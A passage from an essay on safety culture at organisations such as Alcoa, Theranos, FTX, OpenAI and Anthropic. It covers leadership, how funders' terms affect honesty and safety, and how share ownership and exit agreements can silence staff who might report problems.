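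O'Neill backed this goal with most of the means on Schein's list. Michaels writes that O'Neill required plants to report all injuries directly to him and had Alcoa's current injury rate posted on its website. O'Neill also gave workers his phone number so they could report unsafe conditions, and publicly penalised managers who failed to report problems. When lawyers worried that displaying injured employees' names would invite lawsuits, he promised to pay any damages personally, as EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) recounts, and staff could see that this promise might cost him money.

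Alcoa's lost-workday rate fell from 1.86 cases per 100 workers to 0.23 during O'Neill's 13 years there, according to EHS Today. It kept falling after he left. ISHN's *How many CEOs have you heard say that?* gives 0.14 for February 2001, and Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013) gives 0.082 for September 2013. If the figures are right, the safety norm lasted more than a decade after he left.

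#### What else could explain the fall

Alcoa was already safer than most companies when O'Neill arrived. He put the US average in 1987 at 5.0, but it was 3.8 according to official figures in Conway and Svenson (1998), *Occupational injury and illness rates, 1992–96*. Even by the lower figure, Alcoa started at about half the average, so O'Neill's predecessors deserve some of the credit for its record.

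Work was also becoming safer across the country. The rate of deaths from injuries at work fell by 43% between 1980 and 1995, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Deaths are hard to hide, so the fall was probably real. Conway and Svenson found that the total injury rate in primary aluminium production fell by 32% between 1992 and 1996, one of the largest falls among dangerous industries. They mainly credit reforms and safety programmes that followed a rise in the cost of compensating injured workers, from $22.3 billion in 1985 to $45.7 billion in 1992. That rise gave every employer a reason to prevent injuries, regardless of its chief executive's views.

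Alcoa still outpaced these trends. Its rate fell by about 15% a year under O'Neill, compared with 9% a year for injuries in primary aluminium (which included Alcoa's own smelters) and 1% a year for the national lost-workday rate between 1987 and 1996. But other ambitious companies later matched Alcoa's pace, so that pace did not require a uniquely gifted leader. The Conference Board (2003) surveyed leading US companies and found that their lost-time rates had fallen by more than 40% in three years, or about 16% a year.

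Some of the fall may also reflect how companies count injuries. Audits that Conway and Svenson describe found that US workplaces failed to record about a quarter of lost-workday cases in 1986, and almost as many ten years later. O'Neill's phone number and penalties should have made hiding injuries harder, although displaying injured workers' names may have made some too embarrassed to report an injury. Hidden injuries could explain the whole fall only if Alcoa had gone from recording every case to recording one in eight, which seems unlikely with so much attention on the figures.

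Injured workers may also have returned sooner to lighter duties. Across the US, the share of lost-workday cases in which someone actually stayed away from work fell from 76.9% in 1992 to 64.7% in 1996. A company that counts only days away can lower its rate this way without preventing any injuries. At the Conference Board's companies, lost-time cases fell almost twice as fast as all recordable injuries, which suggests something similar may have happened there.

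Other companies regarded Alcoa as a leader in safety. According to the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), General Motors compared itself with Alcoa, DuPont and Allied Signal in the 1990s and concluded that it was at least ten times worse on safety. But DuPont was in that group too, and what happened later at LaPorte is a reason for caution about such reputations.

O'Neill probably made Alcoa much safer, because its injury rate fell faster than the rest of the industry's and his methods resemble those that the Saskatchewan surveys support. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to him, since we can't observe Alcoa under an ordinary chief executive over the same years. The financial results are even harder to attribute to him, because American shares in general rose steeply while Alcoa's market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000.

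Attention to one kind of harm also did not guarantee attention to others. In 1991 Alcoa pleaded guilty to illegally handling toxic waste at a plant in New York State and agreed to pay $7.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$7.5-Million Alcoa Pollution Fine*. Some of the conduct dated from 1989, two years after O'Neill took charge. He said that the company had a clear environmental policy "which was not followed in this instance". Staff at the plant apparently knew that O'Neill tracked injuries, but had not learned that waste mattered as much. The same imbalance could develop at an AI lab whose leader asks every week about stolen model weights but never about misleading claims to customers.

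### What a leader can do in a week

A leader who wants to strengthen these norms can start with visible decisions that require giving something up. No study has tested which actions staff notice within a week, so the suggestions here are inferences from the experiments, the surveys and the Alcoa case.

The quickest step is to change what meetings are about. At the rocket company, the chief executive could open Monday's meeting with unresolved faults instead of the launch schedule, starting with the one that has been open longest. If the company fixes that fault by Friday and tells everyone what it cost, staff will have seen a leader put attention and money into safety. Michaels recommends tracking how quickly an organisation deals with serious hazards after someone identifies them, and the chief executive could ask about this the following Monday.

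Leaders can also encourage honesty by correcting false impressions that benefit them. A chief executive who told an investor that an engine had passed its tests, when it had passed only some, should send the investor a correction and copy in the test engineers. This models honesty better than a speech, because the engineers can see that the correction might cost the company money. It also gives the leader some practice at receiving an awkward reply, which will matter when staff bring bad news.

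A leader can find out in a day what the organisation's bonuses reward, though redesigning them takes longer. Leaders should immediately end any bonus that depends on a low number of reported injuries or faults, and explain why. Michaels suggests rewarding managers for how well the safety system works, using measures such as hazards found and fixed, training, and time taken to act on investigators' recommendations. Managers can raise their hazard totals by reporting trivial ones, so someone should read a sample of the reports.

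Since a chief executive's influence seems to pass through senior managers, a private conversation with each of them may do more than a message to all staff. The chief executive can ask which deadlines put the most pressure on safety checks, move at least one of them, and say that the next performance review will cover safety. Tucker and Germain list ten questions for chief executives, including whether they consider safety when setting production schedules and when promoting people. Senior managers could answer these questions about the chief executive anonymously, which would be more informative than the chief executive's own answers.

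Staff may notice all this and still wait to see whether it lasts. In Tucker's surveys, organisations' scores for top managers' commitment to safety correlated at 0.84 from one year to the next, so such reputations seem to change slowly. A leader should therefore choose actions they can repeat in a bad month, when an overdue fix is expensive and an investor is already unhappy.

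## Choosing funders and the terms of their money

An unhappy investor may simply ask when an overdue fix will be finished. But if that investor is due to pay the next $20 million in June, the chief executive will take the question as a warning, and so will managers whose salaries depend on the money.

Funders affect norms before they pay anything, because they choose whom to fund. Suppose one founder promises investors a rocket launch in 18 months, while a rival gives an honest estimate of three years. Investors who check neither claim will tend to pick the founder who exaggerates, and other founders will learn to exaggerate too. Founders also choose their funders. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, sought out very rich families to avoid possible pressure from larger investment firms to go public, according to testimony in Bloomberg's *How Elizabeth Holmes lured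 rich families to back Theranos*.

After investing, funders may have board seats or a veto over decisions such as selling the company. A veto is the weaker right, because an investor can use it to block a merger but not to order an audit or replace the chief executive. Funders also set targets. If the invented rocket company gets its $20 million only by launching before 30 June, an engineer who reports a fault in May is putting colleagues' jobs at risk, even if no investor has asked anyone to keep quiet.

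Managers learn what outsiders care about from the checks investors make before investing (due diligence). If investors always ask about growth and never about failed tests, a company has little reason to keep good records of failed tests. Investors also have less reason to ask awkward questions while the company's value is rising, because the answers could lower the value of their own shares. The threat to withhold the next round of funding is strongest when cash is short, so a company with four months of cash left can refuse its funders much less than one with three years' worth.

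### Financial pressure and injuries

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' earnings every quarter, and a company's share price may fall sharply if it misses them. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied how this pressure affects safety, and summarise their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Companies that met or only just beat the forecast, often a sign that managers had strained to reach it, had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the rates as one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27 at other companies. After controlling for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*.

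Among the companies that barely reached their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each employee. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This suggests that earnings pressure does less damage when others make injuries expensive for the company.

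Scrutiny from investors can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts following them had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts who ask about safety may therefore help make workplaces safer, even though their forecasts create pressure.

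A shortage of money seems to be dangerous as well. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. They then studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a US tax break on foreign profits in 2004, the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and large swings in the oil price. From these, they estimated that injuries would fall by 8.4% to 11.9% if cash flow rose by one standard deviation. They concede that each result has other possible explanations, but a single alternative would have to explain all three. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also worsened when companies broke the conditions of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

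*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell at US companies after private equity firms took them off the stock market, even though such buyouts usually involve a lot of borrowed money. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to similar workplaces. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just hiding injuries better. The fall in injuries was smaller after buyouts that used more debt, which fits the earlier finding.

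Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored it more closely. The fall was also larger at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders traded often, perhaps because a buyout freed managers from quarterly targets. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that analysts improve safety.

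Plentiful money does not always make work safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that injuries and safety violations in US metal mines rose when metal prices did. Injuries fell when mines received extra cash that did not raise the reward for producing more. When prices are high, a mine loses more money for every hour that work stops. AI labs in a boom can likewise afford more safety work but lose more by delaying a release. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at an AI lab.

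These studies concern physical injuries, and none measures whether staff told the truth. They suggest that a founder should consider how much debt the company will carry, how close its deadlines are and what the investor will monitor, as well as the type of investor.

### Why venture investors miss fraud

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, knowing that most will fail and a few may make a fortune. In one survey, these firms reported spending an average of 118 hours on each investment and calling ten references. But in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, Aran and Packin (2025) argue that investors are less careful in booms, when they compete to offer money quickly. Many then rely on "proxy due diligence", assuming that a company is sound because well-known investors have already backed it. The company can go unchecked if those investors made the same assumption.

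Skipping checks can be rational for an investor. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, of which one returns $500 million and the rest return nothing. The average profit per investment is $15 million. If a month of extra checks would drive away 5% of founders, the checks cost the fund an average of $0.75 million per deal. If 2% of the companies are frauds and the checks would catch them all, they save an average of only $0.2 million per deal, so the fund does better without them. Customers and employees, who may have trusted the company because of its investors, don't have stakes in 19 other companies to offset their losses.

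The law does little to correct this. Aran and Packin explain that agreements between venture firms and their own investors usually protect the firms from claims over honest mistakes. *Private Company Fraud and Enforcement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) points out that US anti-fraud law covers private companies, but regulators still concentrate on public ones.

The best data on fraud come from *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which identified 614 US start-ups with venture funding that had faced fraud allegations. Among newly listed companies, those with venture backing were 54% more likely to face fraud lawsuits than comparable companies without it. Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. If 15 in 1,000 start-ups in the second group committed fraud, about 28 in 1,000 founder-controlled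 start-ups would.

Fraud was also more likely at start-ups that had more investors, each of whom could leave the monitoring to the others, and at those that first raised money in a boom. Founders' age, gender and education did not predict fraud once the researchers accounted for governance. Founders accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused. A revised version by Dyck and colleagues, which covers 654 start-ups, reaches broadly the same conclusions.

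The link with founder control is large but hard to interpret. The main sample includes allegations that courts dismissed, but the results hold without them. They also hold within individual companies as control changed, so permanent differences between founders can't explain them. However, a founder with something to hide may fight harder for control. Investors who control a board can also dismiss a founder quietly, while those who don't may have to sue, and only the lawsuit would appear in the data.

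Funders can't count on staff to expose a fraud. The University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* (2026) describes research on how fraud became embedded through a dominant founder, weak safeguards and employees' loyalty to the company's mission. Such loyalty is common at organisations founded to do good, so their funders should be more careful.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Most of its money came from outside the venture capital industry. The DeVos family, whose fortune came from the sales company Amway, invested $100 million, and the hedge fund PFM invested $96 million. The pharmacy chain Walgreens put in $140 million, according to Fortune (2021).

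Some of these investors tried to vet Theranos. The DeVos family's representative, Lisa Peterson, questioned Holmes and toured the company, and Bloomberg reports that Holmes supplied thick binders and a personal blood test. But Newser reports that the family did not talk to Walgreens, outside scientists or regulatory experts. The family also did not know that Theranos had earned no revenue in 2012 or 2013.

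PFM's Brian Grossman went further and had his blood tested at a Walgreens store without telling Theranos. He was surprised when staff drew it from a vein the ordinary way, according to The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. He also asked to speak to Walgreens about the technology. Theranos's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, talked him out of it by saying that relations with Walgreens were at a sensitive point, Courthouse News reports, and PFM still invested.

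*United States v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal court's opinion, describes what investors saw. At demonstrations, important guests gave blood and watched a Theranos device appear to test it. The device was running a program that tested nothing, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes also put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about the technology, though none of those companies had validated it. Investors took the reports for independent endorsements.

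The financial claims were just as misleading. Holmes and Balwani told Grossman that Theranos had earned $200 million from the US Department of Defense. Peterson received a forecast of $230 million in profit by the end of 2015. The company reported total income of less than $2 million to the tax authorities for that year. Employees had warned Holmes and Balwani that the device was unreliable, but the two leaders had dismissed the warnings or blamed something else.

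Juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients. Holmes received just over 11 years in prison and Balwani almost 13, and the court ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, according to Courthouse News. The appeal court upheld the convictions and sentences in February 2025. At trial, Holmes's lawyer had pressed investors about what they failed to check, but an investor's carelessness did not excuse the lies.

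It still matters to other funders because the useful checks were easy to make. Pfizer's representative testified that Theranos had given evasive answers to technical questions, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. One call to Pfizer could have exposed the report as false. Safeway, a supermarket chain that also backed Theranos, told the court it had spent at least 100 hours on due diligence, but reviewing material that the founder supplies is a poor substitute for such a call.

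### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, raised about $2 billion from far more experienced investors, including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, SoftBank and BlackRock. Sequoia invested $214 million after what it called a rigorous process, and Tiger Global hired the consultancy Bain before investing $38 million. Aran and Packin conclude that investors looked mainly at FTX's technology and market and neglected the risks of fraud and poor governance.

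Investors had an obvious reason to ask how FTX dealt with Alameda Research, because Bankman-Fried also owned that trading firm. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested $278 million in FTX, testified in 2023 that he had asked, and that Bankman-Fried had assured him Alameda got no special treatment. Huang was also worried that FTX had no proper board. Bankman-Fried resisted giving investors board seats, and Paradigm invested without one. People who had quit Alameda in 2018 could have told investors why they no longer trusted Bankman-Fried.

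FTX's software let Alameda withdraw up to $65 billion more than it had, so Alameda could spend other customers' deposits. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he helped backdate transactions so that FTX could claim more than $1 billion in revenue for 2021. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them.

John Ray, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy and had managed Enron after its collapse, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, and managers approved expenses with emojis in an online chat. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion and investors $1.7 billion.

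Huang asked the right question but accepted the answer of the person with the most reason to lie. An investor could have refused to invest unless an outside auditor examined Alameda's account at FTX. In the 2021 market, however, Bankman-Fried would probably have taken someone else's money. This makes proxy due diligence hard for one investor to fix, though an investor who walks away at least avoids adding to the company's reputation.

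FTX also funded other organisations through its charitable Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million by September 2022, much of it to groups working on risks from AI and pandemics. The fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed, and some recipients had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $27 million. A charity that depends on a single donor has reason to investigate that donor, although charities rarely investigate their donors.

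### OpenAI's funders

Elon Musk influenced how OpenAI presented itself before it launched. In November 2015 he urged the other founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment. He argued that a much smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI, he gave less than $45 million, and other donors gave just over $90 million.

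A second funder can make it possible to refuse the first one's terms, as OpenAI's dispute with Musk shows. In 2017, when the founders discussed creating a company to raise more money, Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI says that he withheld funding during the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries until the talks ended. The other founders refused to give one person that much control, and Musk left the board in 2018. His later lawsuit, which went to trial, gave a very different account of who had betrayed the mission.

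Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, bought influence more explicitly. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, about a third of OpenAI's annual spending at the time. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety and governance. The foundation wrote that it made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would pay for. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties can give a funder better information, but they make it harder for the funder to act as an independent check.

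Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more from 2023. It asked for commercial rights instead of a board seat. OpenAI would use Microsoft's cloud computing and license technology to Microsoft. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This formally protected the nonprofit's mission, but by then OpenAI could not train its models without Microsoft's computers. Microsoft's part in Altman's return in November 2023 suggests how much influence that dependence gave it.

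Later investors tied their funding to a change in OpenAI's structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI, which also had its own reasons to restructure, did so that October. State attorneys general won concessions on safety and nonprofit control, but the nonprofit had to negotiate with billions of dollars at stake.

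Interconnects' 2024 essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* predicted this kind of pressure. It argues that labs can raise enough money for the next generation of models only if they look normal to traditional investors or already belong to a large technology company.

### Anthropic's funders

Anthropic's early money came largely from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led its first round of $124 million in 2021. Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022, and FTX and Alameda supplied $500 million of its $580 million. Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. When FTX collapsed, Anthropic was therefore left with an embarrassing shareholder who had no formal say in how it was run. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

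Larger companies followed, with Amazon investing $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. Neither got a board seat, but both sell Anthropic computing power, and Amazon secured a commitment that Anthropic would train models on its chips. An investor without a board seat still has influence if it is also a supplier that Anthropic would struggle to replace.

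Anthropic's decision about money from the Gulf states shows a leader weighing this kind of influence in private. In 2024 the company reportedly ruled out Saudi investors as buyers of FTX's stake in it on national security grounds, though a fund linked to Abu Dhabi's government bought a large part of the stake. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, but thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

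Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the Gulf states no control. But he warned in the memo that Anthropic's hope of further investment could give them "soft power", and said the company should hold firm if they asked for more than a financial stake. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead another in February 2026.

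The memo was more honest with staff than a statement about valued partners would have been. Its reasoning is still risky, because a company that must stay at the frontier can use the same argument to justify accepting almost any funder. A founder who wants to keep to a limit should write it down before anyone offers the money.

### Influence or credibility

Supporters of safety-minded funding can point to its effects on governance at OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grant put Karnofsky, who was concerned about AI risk, on OpenAI's board when the organisation was small. Helen Toner, who had worked at the foundation, joined the board in 2021 after Karnofsky left, and was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. At Anthropic, early investors who shared the founders' worries gave them time to set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company needed tens of billions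 of dollars.

Critics reply that the money helped start a race and made those in it look responsible. A grant from a foundation known for its concern about AI risk could reassure recruits who might otherwise have stayed away. The grant's financial weight also shrank quickly, because Microsoft's first investment, two years later, was 33 times as large. When the directors finally used their power to remove Altman, he was back within five days. Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind in the hope of making it safer, told Semafor in 2023 that he thought this strategy had failed.

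The critics are right that a small early grant by itself gives a funder little lasting leverage. The board seat outlasted the grant because it was a legal right, but that right was not enough once staff and a much larger funder opposed the directors. The argument that the grant lent OpenAI credibility is harder to test, because OpenAI had famous founders and might have recruited just as well without the grant, and nobody knows what it would have done with a different board. A funder in this position should count the reputation it lends as part of its contribution, and be ready to withdraw that support publicly.

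### Choosing the terms

Limiting investors' control protects a careful founder from impatient investors, but it also removes a check on a dishonest founder. Non-voting shares kept Bankman-Fried out of Anthropic's decisions, while FTX had no investor directors to restrain him. A reasonable compromise is to give the deciding board votes to independent directors whom neither the founder nor the investors can remove alone. Dyck and colleagues found less fraud both where investors had control and where control was shared, so a founder can get the benefit without giving investors full control.

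Founders who want to be able to refuse a funder should raise money well before they need it, from more than one source, and with little debt. This usually means selling more of the company at a lower price. They should still avoid having dozens of small investors, since each may leave the monitoring to someone else. Giving one lead investor a written duty to check the accounts and safety records and report its findings to the others would reduce that problem.

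A funder should ask for the right to speak to staff, customers and auditors without the founder present, and use it before paying. It is also worth calling at least one former employee and one organisation whose endorsement the founder relies on, and trying the product unannounced. If the founder refuses, the funder can wait. These checks take days, and they would have exposed important lies at Theranos. The main argument against them is that a rival may close the deal first, but this is a weaker reason to hurry for a foundation whose purpose is safety than for a small investor.

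Donors can also choose to pay all at once or in stages. Staged payments let a donor stop if the recipient breaks its promises, but they give staff a reason to hide bad news before each payment. Paying up front removes that reason, but it also removes most of the donor's leverage. A donor could instead guarantee a year's costs and make the rest depend on whether the recipient reports honestly, including about failures, rather than on its results.

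Investors who insist on a deadline can still limit the harm. The rocket company's contract could extend the June deadline automatically whenever the head of testing calls a halt, with an outside engineer to confirm the fault. Investors might wait a few weeks longer for the launch, but an engineer who found a fault in May could report it without costing the company $20 million.

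## Keeping people free to report problems

A contract that allows for delays removes one reason to hide a fault, but the engineer who finds it must still decide whether to tell anyone. At Theranos, staff warnings to Elizabeth Holmes had no effect until a few employees risked reporting the problems outside the company.

### Why people stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about problems they had not raised at work. Of these, 85% remembered at least one time they felt unable to tell their boss about something important. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as negative or a troublemaker. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The study is small, and people may not want to admit that they kept quiet for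 money, but it suggests that an organisation can silence its staff without threatening them.

Fear of punishment is often reasonable, though. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Of the publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. The figure for everyone who reports a problem is probably much lower, because people whose managers listen rarely end up in such a dataset.

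Loyalty, like fear, can stop people from reporting problems. Someone who believes in an organisation's purpose may worry that a complaint will help its enemies. At an AI lab, staff who think a rival is more reckless can persuade themselves that protecting their own lab's reputation protects the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he sometimes felt there was excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

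The belief that nothing will change usually comes from experience. If an engineer at the invented rocket company reports a faulty valve in March and hears nothing by June, they have little reason to report a faulty pump in July. This is true even if the managers fixed the valve within a week but never told the engineer.

### How one reaction teaches everyone else

Staff are much more likely to hear about a bad reaction to a report than a good one. Colleagues notice when a company dismisses someone who reported a problem, but often only two or three people know when a manager handles a report well and the fault is fixed.

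Suppose 20 people at the rocket company report problems in a year. Managers treat 19 of them well and force one out. Staff hear about the person who was forced out, but about only two of those who were treated well. From what they have heard, one in three people who report a problem loses their job, although the real figure is one in 20. If a company wants staff to know how it usually responds to reports, it has to publicise the good outcomes, with the permission of those who reported.

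Employees react more to why they think a colleague was dismissed than to the actual reason. If a company dismisses someone a month after they reported a fault, it may discourage everyone else from reporting problems, even if it had sound reasons for the dismissal.

### Psychological safety

The organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson studies what makes people willing to take such risks with their colleagues. She defines psychological safety as a belief, shared by a team's members, that they can safely take interpersonal risks within the team, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or questioning the boss. A psychologically safe team can still have high standards and uncomfortable moments, and may well argue more than a fearful one.

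In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors, but found that they tended to have the highest rates of detected errors. The rates ranged from roughly 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor how staff had rated their teams, interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

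Nurses in the open units were probably reporting mistakes that nurses elsewhere hid. Eight units are too few to prove this, and the open units may really have made more errors. Edmondson tested the idea on a larger scale in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at one manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback, and outside observers gave higher performance ratings to teams that did these things. As with most such surveys, success may also have made the teams feel safer.

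As with injury records, a rise in fault reports can be a good sign. A chief executive who sees them double after telling staff to speak up should not assume that the work has got worse.

However, psychological safety mainly concerns how colleagues treat each other. An engineer may feel at ease with their own team and still worry about the company's lawyers or the value of their shares.

### Shares and silence

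In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) examined whether stock options were linked to employees' silence about misreporting. Options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so they lose their value if the share price falls below it. Companies that misreported their finances granted more options to ordinary staff while doing so. Among these companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

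The three researchers interpret this as a sign that managers had an incentive to buy silence, but they cannot observe what the managers intended. A company with an inflated share price may simply find options a cheap way to pay people, and staff who are enthusiastic enough to want options may be slower to suspect fraud. The study also concerns false accounts, and staff might behave differently if lives were at risk. Whatever the managers intended, the options give staff a reason to keep quiet, so a board faces much the same danger.

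#### What $2 million in shares puts at risk

Suppose an engineer at the rocket company earns $240,000 a year and owns $2 million of shares that they cannot yet sell. The engineer is thinking of telling a regulator that managers are hiding a serious engine fault. All the probabilities here are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that the company will cancel the shares or shut the engineer out of every chance to sell them. The expected loss is $200,000.
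- If the company leaves the shares alone, there is a 50% chance that the news will reduce its value by a fifth, which would cost the engineer $400,000. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $180,000.
- There is a 30% chance of dismissal followed by six months without work. The expected loss is 0.3 × $120,000, or $36,000.

In total, the engineer can expect to lose $416,000 by speaking, while a colleague on the same salary with no shares can expect to lose $36,000. The shares account for more than nine-tenths of the engineer's expected loss.

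Shares can also give people a reason to speak. Suppose the engineer's silence would create a 40% chance of the fault destroying a rocket and reducing the company's value by 70%. The expected loss on the engineer's $2 million in shares would be 0.4 × 0.7 × $2 million, or $560,000. If speaking would prevent the accident, it is the cheaper choice. But if the engineer expects to sell half the shares before the fault shows, the expected loss falls to $280,000, and saying nothing becomes cheaper. Long-term ownership can therefore encourage honesty, but people may be least likely to report problems when they are about to sell shares.

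#### People who can afford to speak

Wealth can have the opposite effect. Someone with $20 million in the bank can lose $2 million in shares without changing how they live, and a researcher whom every lab wants to hire won't spend six months out of work. Curi reports that top AI researchers' perks include favourable vesting schedules (the timetables for gaining ownership of their shares) and largely permissive rules about what they post online.

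According to Mills, researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised both companies, so his statement could have cost him money and was unlikely to make him any.

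These cases suggest that the size of someone's stake matters less than whether they could live without it and whether the company can still take it away. An employee who has sold $2 million of shares is much freer to report problems than one who is still waiting to sell them. A founder who wants staff to speak up can let them sell some shares every year, and let former employees sell on the same terms. The drawback is that staff who have sold shares also find it easier to leave.

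### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned and which for many were worth millions of dollars.

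Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could describe the choice publicly.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. A few days later, Vox published company documents from 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. In letters to departing staff, other executives told them to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares, and in one case the company pressed for an answer within seven days. The company could also exclude former employees from the share sales that might let them cash out.

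Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But it shows that he approved the power, and that the provision was more than a clause a junior lawyer had added to the exit papers.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The next month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's earlier agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to the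 authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. It later set up a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns.

Even if OpenAI never took back anyone's shares, as Altman said, the threat still had an effect, because former staff could not know that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out. The secrecy clause also misled outsiders. Until May 2024, they might have been reassured by how few former employees criticised OpenAI, without knowing that those employees could lose their shares for doing so.

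#### Anthropic's agreements

After the news about OpenAI, people on the online forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had similar contracts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested shares. He said it had, however, included such terms by default in severance agreements, which give departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the US.

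McCandlish said that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

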